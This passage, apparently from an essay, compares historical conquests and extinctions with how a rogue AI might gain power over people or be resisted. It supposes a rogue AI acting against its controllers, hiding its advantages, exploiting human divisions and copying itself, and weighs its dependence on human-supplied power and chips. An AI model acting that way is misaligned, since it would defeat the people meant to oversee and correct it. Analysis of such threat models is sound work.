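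Like mammoths and unlike rats, humans are large, easy to find and slow to reproduce, and they need a lot of land. But humans can negotiate, learn to make their opponent's weapons and threaten to use nuclear weapons, none of which mammoths could do. People also train AI systems and can switch them off, at least for now, whereas mammoths had no part in creating humans. The largest difference may be that people can use AI themselves. People with AI that works for them are not in the mammoths' position, so the outcome depends heavily on how widely AI spreads and whether it reliably serves its users.

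We also cannot tell from the comparison how much of human success came from intelligence alone. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but most of the extinctions came in the last 50,000 years, as people spread across the world with better tools. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and still disappeared within a few thousand years of our arrival in Europe, for reasons that researchers dispute. Accumulated knowledge and large populations may have mattered as much as intelligence. An AI might acquire both much faster than people did, because it can copy itself and what it has learned.

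### What carries over to states and to a rogue AI

A state with advanced AI would still have citizens, borders and rivals with nuclear weapons, so most of the historical findings should apply to it in some form. Rivals will copy what they can, and weak states will often give way without a war when they can see they would lose. Skill should still multiply the effect of technology, since two armies with the same models may use them very differently. Hostile people will also remain hard to govern, at least until machines can do most of the policing.

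Far fewer of these limits would apply to a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of everyone who is supposed to control it. Insurgents who won usually did so by making a foreign army go home. A rogue AI would have no voters to tire of the war and might have nowhere to withdraw to. People also could not count on being more determined than the AI, since both sides might be fighting for survival.

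The Spanish conquests and the codebreaking in the Battle of the Atlantic are more relevant to advanced AI, because an AI could also exploit its opponents' divisions and hide its advantages. People would have a very strong reason to unite against a rogue AI, but only once they knew about it. Even then, some might not help, since frightened states have often left the fighting to others.

A rogue AI would also need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people currently provide. Few conquerors had this weakness. Cortés depended on his Tlaxcalan allies, but he could feed himself without them.

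Some of the historical numbers don't apply to advanced AI. Weak sides have succeeded in about half of asymmetric wars since 1950, partly because colonial rule was ending. Rome and the Han led their regions for centuries, but how long they led depended on how quickly people could travel, raise armies and learn from their neighbours. A lead in AI could last much longer than theirs or end within a year, and how long past empires lasted is very little help in predicting which.
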